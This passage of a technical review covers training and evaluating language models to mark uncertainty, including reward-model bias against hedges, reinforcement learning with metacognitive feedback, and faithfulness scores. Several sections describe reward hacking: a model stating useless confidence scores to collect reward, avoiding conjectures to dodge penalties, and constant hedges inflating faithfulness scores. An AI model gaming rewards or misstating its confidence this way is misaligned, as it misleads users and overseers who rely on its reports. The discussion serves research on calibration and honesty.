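A trainer could instead look at the probability the model gives to each word as it writes, ask it how sure it is, have another model judge the claim, or examine its internal activations. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by which of these checks ought to catch them:

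| The wrong answer | Agreement between samples | Word probabilities | Another model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes each time, with high probability | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Changes each time, with low probability | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Stays the same, with low probability | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Stays the same, with high probability | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if trained independently |

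The pattern mostly held in tests on three models and four sets of short questions. The exception was on 500 questions that have no answer, where the models gave confident fabrications about 90% of the time and all three checks did roughly no better than guessing. "Why did sales fall?" is such a question if the company report gives no cause. The model may answer "the price rise" every time, with high probability, and a judge may find it plausible. The note about grounds exposes the problem because it shows that nothing in the report states the cause.

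The link between word probability and correctness can also reverse when a model's reasoning is turned on. In Althoubi's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer correlated with being right when reasoning was off and with being wrong when it was on. A trainer who set a cut-off in one mode and used it in the other would label sentences backwards, marking the less reliable ones as assertions.

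A model's stated confidence is easy to collect, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that it doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. It is also a poor source of labels, because the trainer is trying to correct how the model expresses confidence.

Internal activations look more promising for repeated errors. Wang trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether an answer was correct. Among answers on which all eight resamples agreed, its AUC was 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best of the simpler signals. The real gain is smaller than it looks, because a probe on a model with random weights reached about 0.63 in a pilot. For one model, using the probe to choose a fifth of the answers for review would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 20% if they were chosen at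 random. A probe is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check by hand, but it would need retraining for each kind of task, because performance dropped when Wang moved it between two sets of financial questions.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a simpler internal measure, the spread of probability over possible next words at the model's last layer. Among answers that the models gave a probability of at least 0.95, this measure had an AUC of 0.69 for one model and 0.73 for another. Agreement between samples was barely better than guessing for both.

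An internal signal can also track the wrong thing. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a single direction in the activations of three models that made their answers more hedged when added and blunter when removed. But how unsure a model sounded correlated only loosely with how much its sampled answers varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another. A trainer who took labels from this direction would be recording how the model already talks, including the guesses it doesn't flag.

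Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen tested whether language models have learned what words like "must" and "may" mean. They judged this from the words that eight open models chose, not from the models' activations. In one experiment, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two of them, the toy "must" be in the third, and if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. The best model chose correctly 95% of the time, but the four small ones scored only 51% to 72%. All the model families did better with "must" than with "may".

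The second experiment used "know", "believe" and "doubt" in stories where one character moves an object without another seeing it. The best model got 73% of the sentences right, and no model got all eight sentences about a story right more than 6% of the time. Models were much better at reporting facts than beliefs. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. But a model can estimate its own confidence well and still pick the wrong word for it, so a trainer should assign the act first and then supply the wording from a fixed list.

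### Telling rival readings from doubt

Suppose a trainer samples 20 answers about the chair's phrase. In ten, the phrase is interpreted as a warning of a dividend cut, in seven as a reference to a new chief executive, and in three as filler. The dividend reading gets a confidence of 0.5, and an uncertain guess about a date could get the same score. But the answers may differ because the phrase allows more than one reading, rather than because the model is uncertain about any fact.

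To tell conjecture from interpretation, the trainer has to read the disagreeing samples. Ji and colleagues describe a standard first step, grouping the samples by meaning and calculating the entropy, which measures how evenly they spread across the groups. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses a simpler number, the share of samples in the largest group. Neither number is enough to tell them apart, because a 10–7–3 split gives the same values whether the groups are three readings of a phrase or three guesses at the year a company was founded.

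The trainer can separate these cases by asking what would settle the disagreement. If looking up a fact would settle it, the model is uncertain. If the same passage supports each group, for a reason that a competent reader would accept, the groups are rival readings. A group that depends on a misread word doesn't count as a rival.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tried to automate a related distinction. It trained probes on smaller models to predict when a much larger model would be more confident about the next word. The paper reasons that if only the smaller model is uncertain, it lacks knowledge, but if both are uncertain, the text may have several plausible continuations. Uncertainty about the next word isn't the same as ambiguity, but a similar probe might help find passages worth showing to people.

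Sampling can't find a rival reading that the model never produces. For any claim that rests on a reading of a text, the trainer should therefore ask the model for the best case for a different reading, even if all 20 samples agree. She can then show both readings to a few competent people. This takes a lot of work, but only a minority of sentences need it, and the note about grounds already identifies them.

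### Choosing the thresholds

Most of the cut-offs in this procedure are choices. Liu and Wang, for example, gave their bands to a model as instructions, and Wang reports results both for six matching answers out of eight and for all eight. Chauhan fitted cut-offs to each set of data, and refitting them on different parts of the same data moved up to 12 percentage points of the answers into or out of a category.

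For a claim that rests on recall, a trainer can at least derive the cut-off from the cost of mistakes. Let W be the cost of asserting something false, H the cost of hedging something true, and p the probability that the claim is true. Asserting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and hedging it has an expected cost of pH. Asserting is therefore better when

p > W / (W + H)

If a false assertion is nine times as bad as a needless hedge, the model should assert a claim only when the probability that it is true is above 0.9. This cut-off should be higher when the user is about to act on the claim and can't easily check it, as with a drug dose. It can be lower for a film recommendation, where constant hedging would annoy users and teach them to ignore the hedges that matter.

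Agreement between samples is not the same as p, the probability of being right. In Wang's data, answers with perfect agreement were right only 77% to 85% of the time, so even the strictest agreement cut-off would have missed a target of 0.9. A trainer has to use questions with known answers to measure how often her own model is right at each level of agreement. If even perfect agreement misses the target, she should require an outside check before labelling a recalled claim as an assertion. A claim that fails the check needs correcting or deleting, because adding "I suspect" would teach the model to state the same error more softly.

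For conjectures, the lower limit of 0.5 comes from Simion's rule. The cut-off for rival readings is looser. A trainer might investigate whenever a second reading appears in at least 4 of the 20 samples. A lower number would catch more real rivals, but people would also have to review many stray misreadings, especially from models whose verdicts change with the wording of the question.

### The sales answer with invented numbers

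To apply the procedure to the sales answer, suppose the company report also shows that sales fell mostly for products whose prices had risen, and the chair's letter in it says that the board will "put the balance sheet first". Suppose too that the model claims a competitor, Norton's, gained the lost customers. These details and all the numbers below are invented. Each silent sample counts as half a contradiction.

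| Claim | Rests on | Agree / contradict / silent | Confidence | Further check | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fell 12% | Supplied source | 17 / 3 / 0 | 0.85 | The figure is in the results table | Assertion |
| The price rise caused the drop | Inference | 18 / 1 / 1 | 0.925 | A lost contract could still explain it | Conjecture |
| The chair is warning of a dividend cut | Reading of a source | 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | Four of ten finance readers prefer another reading | Interpretation |
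| Norton's gained the customers | Recall | 7 / 9 / 4 | 0.45 | Nothing in the report mentions competitors | Guess |

A trainer who used only a confidence cut-off of 0.9 would have let the model assert the price rise and the dividend warning, but made it hedge the one figure the user can look up.

The price-rise claim is now a well-supported conjecture. The pattern across products is much better evidence than timing alone, and the model is right to strongly favour the claim. But the lost contract would produce the same pattern if it covered the same products. More samples wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, but a list of the company's customers might.

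The model never produced a second reading of the dividend claim, so the trainer found the disagreement only by asking people. "I read this as" is now appropriate because the phrase about the balance sheet gives the model a reason to favour its reading. Without that phrase, agreement among the samples would not have justified the wording, however often it occurred.

Of the three claims that the report addresses, the model is least confident in the 12% figure. Suppose the three dissenting samples took their number from the half-year column. The passage is conclusive, so the model should assert the figure flatly, but a reward for matching its wording to its intrinsic confidence would push it to hedge. The trainer can reduce this conflict by having the model quote the relevant table row before it answers, then sampling again. If the samples still disagree with the row, the model is misreading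 the table, and marking the sentence differently won't fix that.

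## Training the model to use the marks

Once the trainer has labelled sentences, she can teach the model to write "I suspect" and "I read this as" where they belong. This will work against some of the model's earlier training. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without "I suspect", the chatbot learns to leave it out.

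### Why preference training favours flat statements

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for this bias in four public datasets in which raters chose between answers. Weakening phrases such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengthening phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters preferred plain text to both. The bias was much stronger in a reward model trained on these comparisons, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86.

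Half a percentage point is a small difference, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse in other ways. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. All five reward models they tested preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When the right answer carried the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained with such a reward model gets higher scores if it states its guesses without hedging.

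Reward models show the same bias when confidence is expressed as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached either a low confidence rating (0 to 3 out of 10) or a high one (7 to 10) to identical answers. The reward models favoured the high rating whether the answer was good or bad. Language models that grade job interviews also seem to favour confident answers. In a small test in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 70B rated none of the hedged answers as showing a clear understanding of the subject, although they had the same technical content as the confident versions.

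*The Polite Liar* draws a broader conclusion from this sort of bias. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about the impression he makes. The paper argues that RLHF trains this indifference into a model that has no intention to deceive anyone. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, complete and fluent, whether or not evidence supports them, so the model learns to sound as though it knows. The paper proposes rewarding justified confidence instead, partly by teaching raters to mark down claims that the model had no grounds for.

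Truth plays some part in the reward, because raters notice some mistakes and reward models learn from that. But a rater who reads that the July price rise caused the drop in sales usually can't see what evidence the model had, so she can't reward it for having any.

Preference training can also add hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After training on an AI judge's preferences, the model used "likely" 2.6 times as often and "seems to" 4.1 times as often across three benchmarks. The judge apparently rated cautious wording higher, and the model learned to use it. So whether preference training adds or removes hedges depends on who or what makes the comparisons.

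Overconfidence can also come from a part of the reward that has nothing to do with hedging. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also stated higher confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. The same training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. Teaching a model to mark its conjectures and later training it to be brief could therefore weaken the marking, since a mark and its reason take up words. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery together in the newly trained model's answers.

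### Prompting, steering, fine-tuning and rewriting

Two papers from 2022 were early attempts at a correction. *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration* (Mielke and colleagues) scored chatbot answers on short scales for confidence and assertiveness. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans) fine-tuned a model to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. Liu and colleagues criticise the first for its coarse scale and the second for needing expensive training in each new domain.

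The easiest method now is a prompt. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts that combine a description of the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty with an instruction to hedge accordingly. It grades the results with a faithfulness score, on which 1 means the wording always matches the model's intrinsic confidence and 0.5 is the score expected if the two are unrelated. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.73 with the best of the new prompts. Deleting the description of self-awareness while keeping the request to hedge lowered the score. This shows that the description changes how the model writes, not that the model has such awareness.

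A trainer could put the draft rule for the three acts directly into a prompt, which works even on models whose weights are secret. Trainers should probably try this first, if only as a baseline for more expensive methods. But the model may follow the instruction badly, or its answers may get worse. When Liu and colleagues tried a MetaFaith prompt on two 8-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of each fell by three or four percentage points.

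Steering, the next step up, uses the direction for hedging that Ji and colleagues found in models' activations. A developer can estimate how unsure the model is of an answer, then push the activations along that direction until the wording matches. She needs access to the model's internals, and Liu and colleagues point out that she also depends on a probe fixed in advance, which may not suit new kinds of question. The method also adjusts only how doubtful the wording sounds, which isn't enough to mark the three acts. It can make "The chair is warning of a dividend cut" sound more doubtful, but it doesn't make the model mention that the chair's phrase could refer to a new chief executive.

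Eikema and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on answers hedged with simple sentence templates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) credits this method with improving the calibration of hedges. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised faithfulness about as much as prompting did, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%. The templates also produced some strange sentences, including one that hedged a statement about the model's own ignorance. Asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the model wrote, "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me."

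A developer can also leave the model alone and edit what it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how sure an answer would sound to different readers, and represent this as a spread of probabilities with an average, μ. They then correct the average using questions with known answers:

μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) is the logarithm of the odds, σ converts the result back into a probability, and w and b are fitted so that the corrected figure matches how often the model is right. Suppose an answer sounds 90% sure, and the fit gives w = 0.5 and b = 0. The odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the corrected figure is 75%. A program looks up hedges that readers would take to mean about 75%, and another language model rewrites the answer to use them.

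Yeh and colleagues report improvements of up to 58% in calibration and up to 66% in faithfulness across five models and three sets of questions. By faithfulness they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, not how well the wording matches the model's own confidence. Both figures are best cases, on questions similar to those used for the fitting.

Rewriting doesn't require training the main model, and it suits conjectures better than steering does because the developer controls the phrases. But the editing model receives only the answer and some hedges. It can change "The price rise caused the drop" to "The price rise probably caused the drop", but without the company report it can't add that the only evidence is the timing. The correction also needs questions with known answers, which are hard to find for disputed readings of a letter.

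### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to write many answers to each question and each answer has to be scored. But it lets a trainer reward exactly the behaviour she wants, if she can measure it.

One option is to correct the reward model's bias against hedges. Fein and colleagues recorded reward models' activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging. They then removed this direction from the activations before the model scored an answer. With the direction removed, the reward models still scored the direct version higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but scored the hedged version higher where they couldn't. This is close to what a trainer would want, and the method needs little labelled data.

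Leng and colleagues adjust the score instead. Let r be the reward model's score for an answer without its stated confidence, r̄ the running average of recent scores, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The new reward is

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

If the average score is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.4 with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.72. An answer that scores 0.6 with the same confidence gets only 0.28, but would have got 0.92 with a stated confidence of 0.1. High confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones. A related version, which retrains the reward model, cut one model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 percentage points and slightly raised its accuracy. In both versions, though, an answer counts as good if the reward model scored it highly or the raters preferred it, and such answers aren't always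 true.

Where the right answer is known, a scoring rule avoids that problem. Stangel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, and Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, are among those who have turned measures of calibration into rewards. The simplest such measure is based on the Brier score. If the model states confidence c, it earns 1 − (c − 1)² when it is right and 1 − c² when it is wrong. If p is its chance of being right, the average reward is

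p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²)

The slope of this expression is 2(p − c), so the average reward is highest when c = p and falls if the model overstates or understates its confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.79 by saying 70%, and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model with a simulated listener, a second model that accepts or rejects each answer. The training favours wording that leads the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Judging wording by its effect is attractive, but only if the simulated listener reacts much as people do. Neither a simulated listener nor a scoring rule can easily handle interpretations, because both need an answer key.

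### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt described here. Their method rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to its intrinsic confidence. The first stage trains the model to put a confidence score after every sentence, and the second turns the scores into words.

For each training question, the model writes 32 answers, with a confidence from 0 to 1 after each sentence. A program estimates each sentence's intrinsic confidence by sampling, then adds up a composite reward:

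| Part of the reward | What earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 minus the squared gap between stated and intrinsic confidence, averaged over the sentences | 12 |
| Factual calibration | 1 minus the squared gap between the average stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) | 1 |
| Correctness | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 1 |
| Format | Two separate scores, one for a perfect layout and one that penalises each violation | 3 each |

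Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type subtracts the average reward of the 32 answers from each answer's reward. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

The new element is a self-judgement. The model sees its question and answer again and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its true confidence. The program compares this prediction with the actual share of sentences in which the two are within 0.10 of each other:

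Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the surplus by 1 + Z. It does not change deficits.

Suppose the stated confidence is close enough in two of an answer's four sentences, so its faithfulness is 0.5, but the model predicted 0.9. Then Z = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and a faithfulness surplus of 0.10 becomes 0.10 × (1 + 0.84) = 0.184. If the model had correctly predicted 0.5, the surplus would have become 0.20. An answer 0.10 below average would stay at −0.10 whatever the model predicted. The multiplier is 1 + Z because multiplying by Z alone could reduce a good answer's surplus to zero if the model's prediction was far off.

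The example also suggests that the self-judgement may contribute little. A serious misjudgement reduced the surplus only from 0.20 to 0.184, and because the error is squared, Z stays at 0.75 or more unless the prediction is off by over half the scale. In practice the formula mostly doubles the credit for above-average answers. Liu and colleagues tested other formulas for Z and other constants in place of the 1, but they report no run with a fixed multiplier, which would separate the effect of the self-judgement from that of the extra credit.

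They trained four small models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions that includes many obscure subjects. Half were questions on which the model had rated its own hedging as most faithful, and half were those on which it had rated it lowest. Training on the highest-rated questions alone left the model too confident when it was unsure, and training on the lowest-rated alone left it too timid when it was sure. The tests covered ten datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and questions with no answer. These are the averages for the two largest models, with faithfulness first and accuracy second:

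| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| Same reward without the scaling by 1 + Z | 0.77 / 40% | 0.51 / 59% |
| Full method, numbers | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |
| Full method, rewritten in words | 0.82 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

The paper reports gains of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning, but that figure comes from Qwen3-8B, on which the standard method failed badly. The gain was about 9% for the other three models. The trained models also beat GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which both had a metacognitive prompt and little or no time to reason. Newer models have since replaced both.

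Before the reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, with the intrinsic confidence already filled in, to teach them the output format. They stress that the skill carries over from one dataset to the other nine, but without that fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's scores average about 0.69 instead of 0.83. A trainer who wants good results on business reports will therefore probably need some examples from them.

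The method also seems sensitive to its settings. In early runs on Llama, cutting the faithfulness weight from 12 to 5 lowered the score on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.50, and raising it to 25 also made the results worse. Removing the reward for correctness reduced accuracy from 39% to 27%. In the full method, replacing 1 + Z with Z alone lowered faithfulness to 0.69 and accuracy to 17%. The team also tried rewarding the model directly for judging itself well. One version reached a faithfulness of 0.83 but only 22% accuracy. A model could also exploit this design by stating useless confidence scores, predicting that they were useless, and collecting the reward.

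For the second stage, Liu and colleagues took hedges that people had rated for how sure they sound and sorted them into narrow bands. The program picks 20 hedges from the band that matches each sentence's number, and a rewriting model works them into the text in a style that suits the reader. Three graduate students compared the results with answers from a model fine-tuned on 120 examples. They preferred the new answers 98% of the time for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suiting the context. The students agreed closely with one another, but the fine-tuned model tends to repeat its templates, and nobody had to make a decision based on the answers.

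The students liked the variety of phrases, but it is a problem for marking speech acts. On the question about *Compliance*, the trained model's answers included "My best guess is" and "I vaguely recall". Both sound unsure, so they suit a low score, but the second also implies that the claim comes from memory, which a score can't establish. The draft rule reserves each phrase for one purpose so that readers can learn what it means. If a rewriting model treats all phrases of similar strength as interchangeable, it will soon swap "I suspect" and "I read this as". The method would also leave the dividend warning without any hedge, because all 20 invented samples agreed on it.

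### Extending the training to three acts

All the methods described so far train the model to express only how sure it is or ought to be. None has a separate target for interpretation. A trainer could probably build one from the same parts, but the proposal below still needs testing.

She would start with pairs of examples that make the same claim on different evidence. In one company report, sales fall soon after a price rise, and the model should write "I suspect the price rise". In the other, sales fall only in the shops that raised prices, and those shops don't differ in any other way, so the model should state the cause flatly. In another pair, the chair writes in one letter that the company must "put the balance sheet first", which may hint at a dividend cut, and announces the cut in the other. The first calls for "I read this as" and the second for a simple report. Without such pairs,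 the model could learn to use one phrase for causes and another for letters, regardless of the evidence. She could add the disputed claims from Shin and colleagues' call-centre data once someone had labelled them.

After fine-tuning on these examples, the trainer could add a reward for choosing the right category. A judge model would read each claim in the finished answer and name the act that the wording performs, and a program would compare this with the act the claim had earned. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 70 should be assertions, 20 conjectures and 10 interpretations. Counting the correct ones would make it far too easy to score well without marking anything:

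| What the model does | Claims correct | Average of the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| States everything flatly | 70% | 33% |
| Writes "I suspect" everywhere | 20% | 33% |
| Gets 90% of assertions and 60% of each other category right | 81% | 70% |

Averaging the three categories discourages both lazy strategies, but it also gives each of the rarer claims more weight. One correct interpretation adds 1/30 to the average, while one correct assertion adds only 1/210. A model that can't tell the two apart would therefore raise its score by writing "I read this as" whenever the chance of an interpretation was above one in eight. To prevent this, the trainer has to penalize needless marks. With these numbers, subtracting a further 1/35 for each one would raise the threshold to one in two. She might want a lower threshold for medical or legal questions, where a missed alternative could do serious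 harm.

Models can exploit two more loopholes in the reward. A model can avoid mismarking conjectures by making none, so the reward should also depend on whether the answer deals with what the user asked. A model can also learn the phrases without the reasons that should follow them. "I suspect" should therefore earn credit only if the model names evidence that is actually in its source, and "I read this as" only if it also gives an alternative reading that a competent reader would accept. Checking these reasons takes the most work, because the judge has to consult the source for every marked claim.

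The self-judgement from Liu and colleagues' method would, in principle, transfer easily. The model would predict what share of its marks were right, and the program would scale its surplus accordingly. But it is unclear what Z contributes, so it makes sense to get the simpler reward working first. Later rounds of preference training could undo either kind of training, so the trainer should include some of the paired examples in those rounds and correct the reward model's bias against hedges before using it again.

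### When the marks become a habit

Training a model to express uncertainty can make it do so too much. The forum post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes a section on "excessive uncertainty about experiences" from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its tests. When users asked about its experiences, the model often gave replies such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic traced these replies using influence functions, which estimate how much particular training data contributed to an output, and often found data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether it is conscious. Anthropic calls the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative".

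The remark concerns Claude's talk about itself, so it isn't evidence that the model hedges too much about sales figures. The post reports the pattern in unrelated conversations too, but gives no counts. More usefully, it separates two ways a model might come to write "I'm genuinely uncertain". The model might have weighed the reasons and found them inconclusive, or its training might simply have rewarded the phrase. The post quotes Kyle Fish of Anthropic as saying that the company aims for Claude's replies to reflect Anthropic's own uncertainty about these questions. That may well be the right view for Claude to express, but it means the phrase can come from a decision by the developer.

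The same thing could happen with "I suspect". LLaVA's extra hedges may be a case of it, since the published counts show that they multiplied but not whether they fell on the doubtful claims. In the sales answer, an overtrained model might write:

> I suspect sales fell by around 12%, though I can't be certain. I suspect the July price rise may have played a part. I read the chair's letter as possibly hinting at a dividend cut, but I could be wrong.

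A program that counted marks would give this full credit. But the user can no longer tell that the first figure is printed in the results table, and she gets no evidence for the second claim and no alternative to the third. A trainer can use the paired reports to check for this habit. If the model still writes "I suspect" when the report establishes the cause, it has learned the phrase but not when to use it.

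## Checking that the marks mean something

To catch a model that has learned the marks only as a habit, an evaluator has to compare the marks with something else, such as the model's confidence, its use of the same phrase on other subjects, or the evidence in the source. It makes sense to start with automated comparisons, because a model that fails those isn't ready for human annotation.

### Whether the model sounds as sure as it is

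Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined the score that much later work has adopted. A second language model, acting as judge, splits an answer into claims and gives each one a decisiveness from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going by the answer alone. Sampling supplies the intrinsic confidence, and then

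faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims

Suppose an answer makes three claims with decisiveness 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's confidence in them is 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. The gaps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, which average 0.20, so the answer scores 0.80. That score is fairly high even though the third claim sounds nearly certain and the model's other answers contradict it more often than not. The good wording of the first two claims won't help a user who acts on the third. An evaluator should report the largest gap in each answer as well as the average.

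Averaging over many answers also lets a model that always sounds certain score well on easy questions. Its score equals its average confidence, which might be 0.9. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore also use the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG, which sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the results. Low-confidence bins count as much as the others, however few answers they hold, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

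A model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence can still score above 0.5, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat as the baseline. They say that a random level of decisiveness also gives 0.5, and this is true of a model that flips a coin between sounding certain and sounding clueless. But a model that always sounds exactly half sure scores 0.75, because its wording is on average only 0.25 away from its confidence.

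So a program could beat every average in *MetaFaith*, which tested 16 models on ten datasets, by putting "there's an even chance that" in front of every sentence, even though this would give the user no information. With no request to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best prompt for each dataset, chosen from a basic set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

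A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence can detect this trick, because hedging every claim equally produces no correlation. *MetaFaith* reports such a correlation, calculated from each model's averages on each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models it was between −0.22 and 0.23, so their wording barely followed their confidence. It would be better to calculate the correlation from individual claims.

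Fixed bins also work badly when a model's confidence covers only a narrow range, because some bins stay empty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected version, cMFG\*, which covers only the range the model actually uses. This is more stable, but it gives a model that always hedges the same way an even higher score. If confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that always sounds 80% sure would score about 0.9. The evaluator should therefore calculate the best score a constant hedge could get on the same data and report it next to the model's. The score of about 0.83 that Liu and colleagues reached by training would be easier to judge against that figure than against 0.5.

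Both inputs to the score need checking too. *MetaFaith* tested the original scoring set-up on 300 short hedged answers and found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the hedges. The paper's own judge reached 0.67, and Gani and colleagues report 0.88 for a newer judge on short texts. For longer texts, *MetaFaith* used 800 passages that people had rated for *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), and its judge's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.68. Individual raters' scores correlated with the group's average at about 0.7, so the judge did roughly as well as one more person would have.

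Confidence is harder to measure, especially in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Gani and colleagues estimated it from the models' hidden states, from the probabilities of their words, and by resampling each step ten times from the same starting point. Which model came out as more faithful depended on the method. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher than QwQ-32B on hidden states (0.77 to 0.73) and word probabilities (0.78 to 0.76), but lower on resampling (0.66 to 0.67). The differences are small, and an evaluator who used only one method could easily have ranked the models wrongly.

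Even a perfectly measured score would mislead a trainer who wants the three acts marked. In the worked example with invented numbers, the model's confidence was 0.85 in the 12% fall, 0.925 that the price rise caused it, and 1.00 in the dividend warning. Suppose the judge gives a flat sentence a decisiveness of 1.0, "I suspect" 0.6 and "I read this as" 0.7. The original answer, which states all three claims flatly, scores 0.93. The properly marked version scores 0.74 because it sounds less sure than the model is about two claims: a cause the model hasn't established and the meaning of a phrase that other readers take differently.

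The faithfulness score is therefore best kept for claims that rest on the model's memory. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains that a faithful "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if the user asked again. The paper calls a confident error an "honest mistake". That fairly describes the model's conduct, but a user who has just changed her prices because of the model's claim will care more about whether the claim was right.

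### Whether each marker keeps its meaning

A model that uses "perhaps" oddly could still be useful if it always used the word in the same way, because readers could learn that its "perhaps" means about 80%. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency in May 2026 with 13 models on 11 datasets. They gave each marker a value equal to the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its "probably" has a value of 0.8. They then measured how far the model's confidence in other sentences with the same marker was from that value.

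For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Part of the 0.11 is ordinary variation between sentences, but the increase suggests that the markers' meaning changed with the subject, so that someone who had learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers about trivia would misread it in answers about law.

A small error isn't always a good sign, because markers that all mean nearly the same thing have little room to shift. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers' values varied within a dataset by only about 8% of the average.

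Liu and Cohan also checked whether markers at least keep their order across datasets, so that "probably" always goes with more confidence than "possibly". When they counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, Qwen3-32B had a rank correlation of 0.88 between datasets. When they excluded unhedged sentences, its correlation fell to 0.27. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, although one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed the same. Most of the models are evidently much less consistent about which hedge they use than about when they hedge.

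An earlier study, by Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, valued each marker by how often the answers containing it were right. If a model is right in 70 of the 100 answers where it says "fairly certain", the phrase is worth 70%. The two studies compare as follows:

| | Liu, Zong and colleagues | Liu and Cohan |
|---|---|---|
| **What a marker's value measures** | How often the model is right | How firmly the model holds the claim |
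| **Scope** | 7 models, 7 datasets | 13 models, 11 datasets |
| **Error within a dataset** | 8% on average | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| **Error across datasets** | 18% on average | 0.12 to 0.29 |
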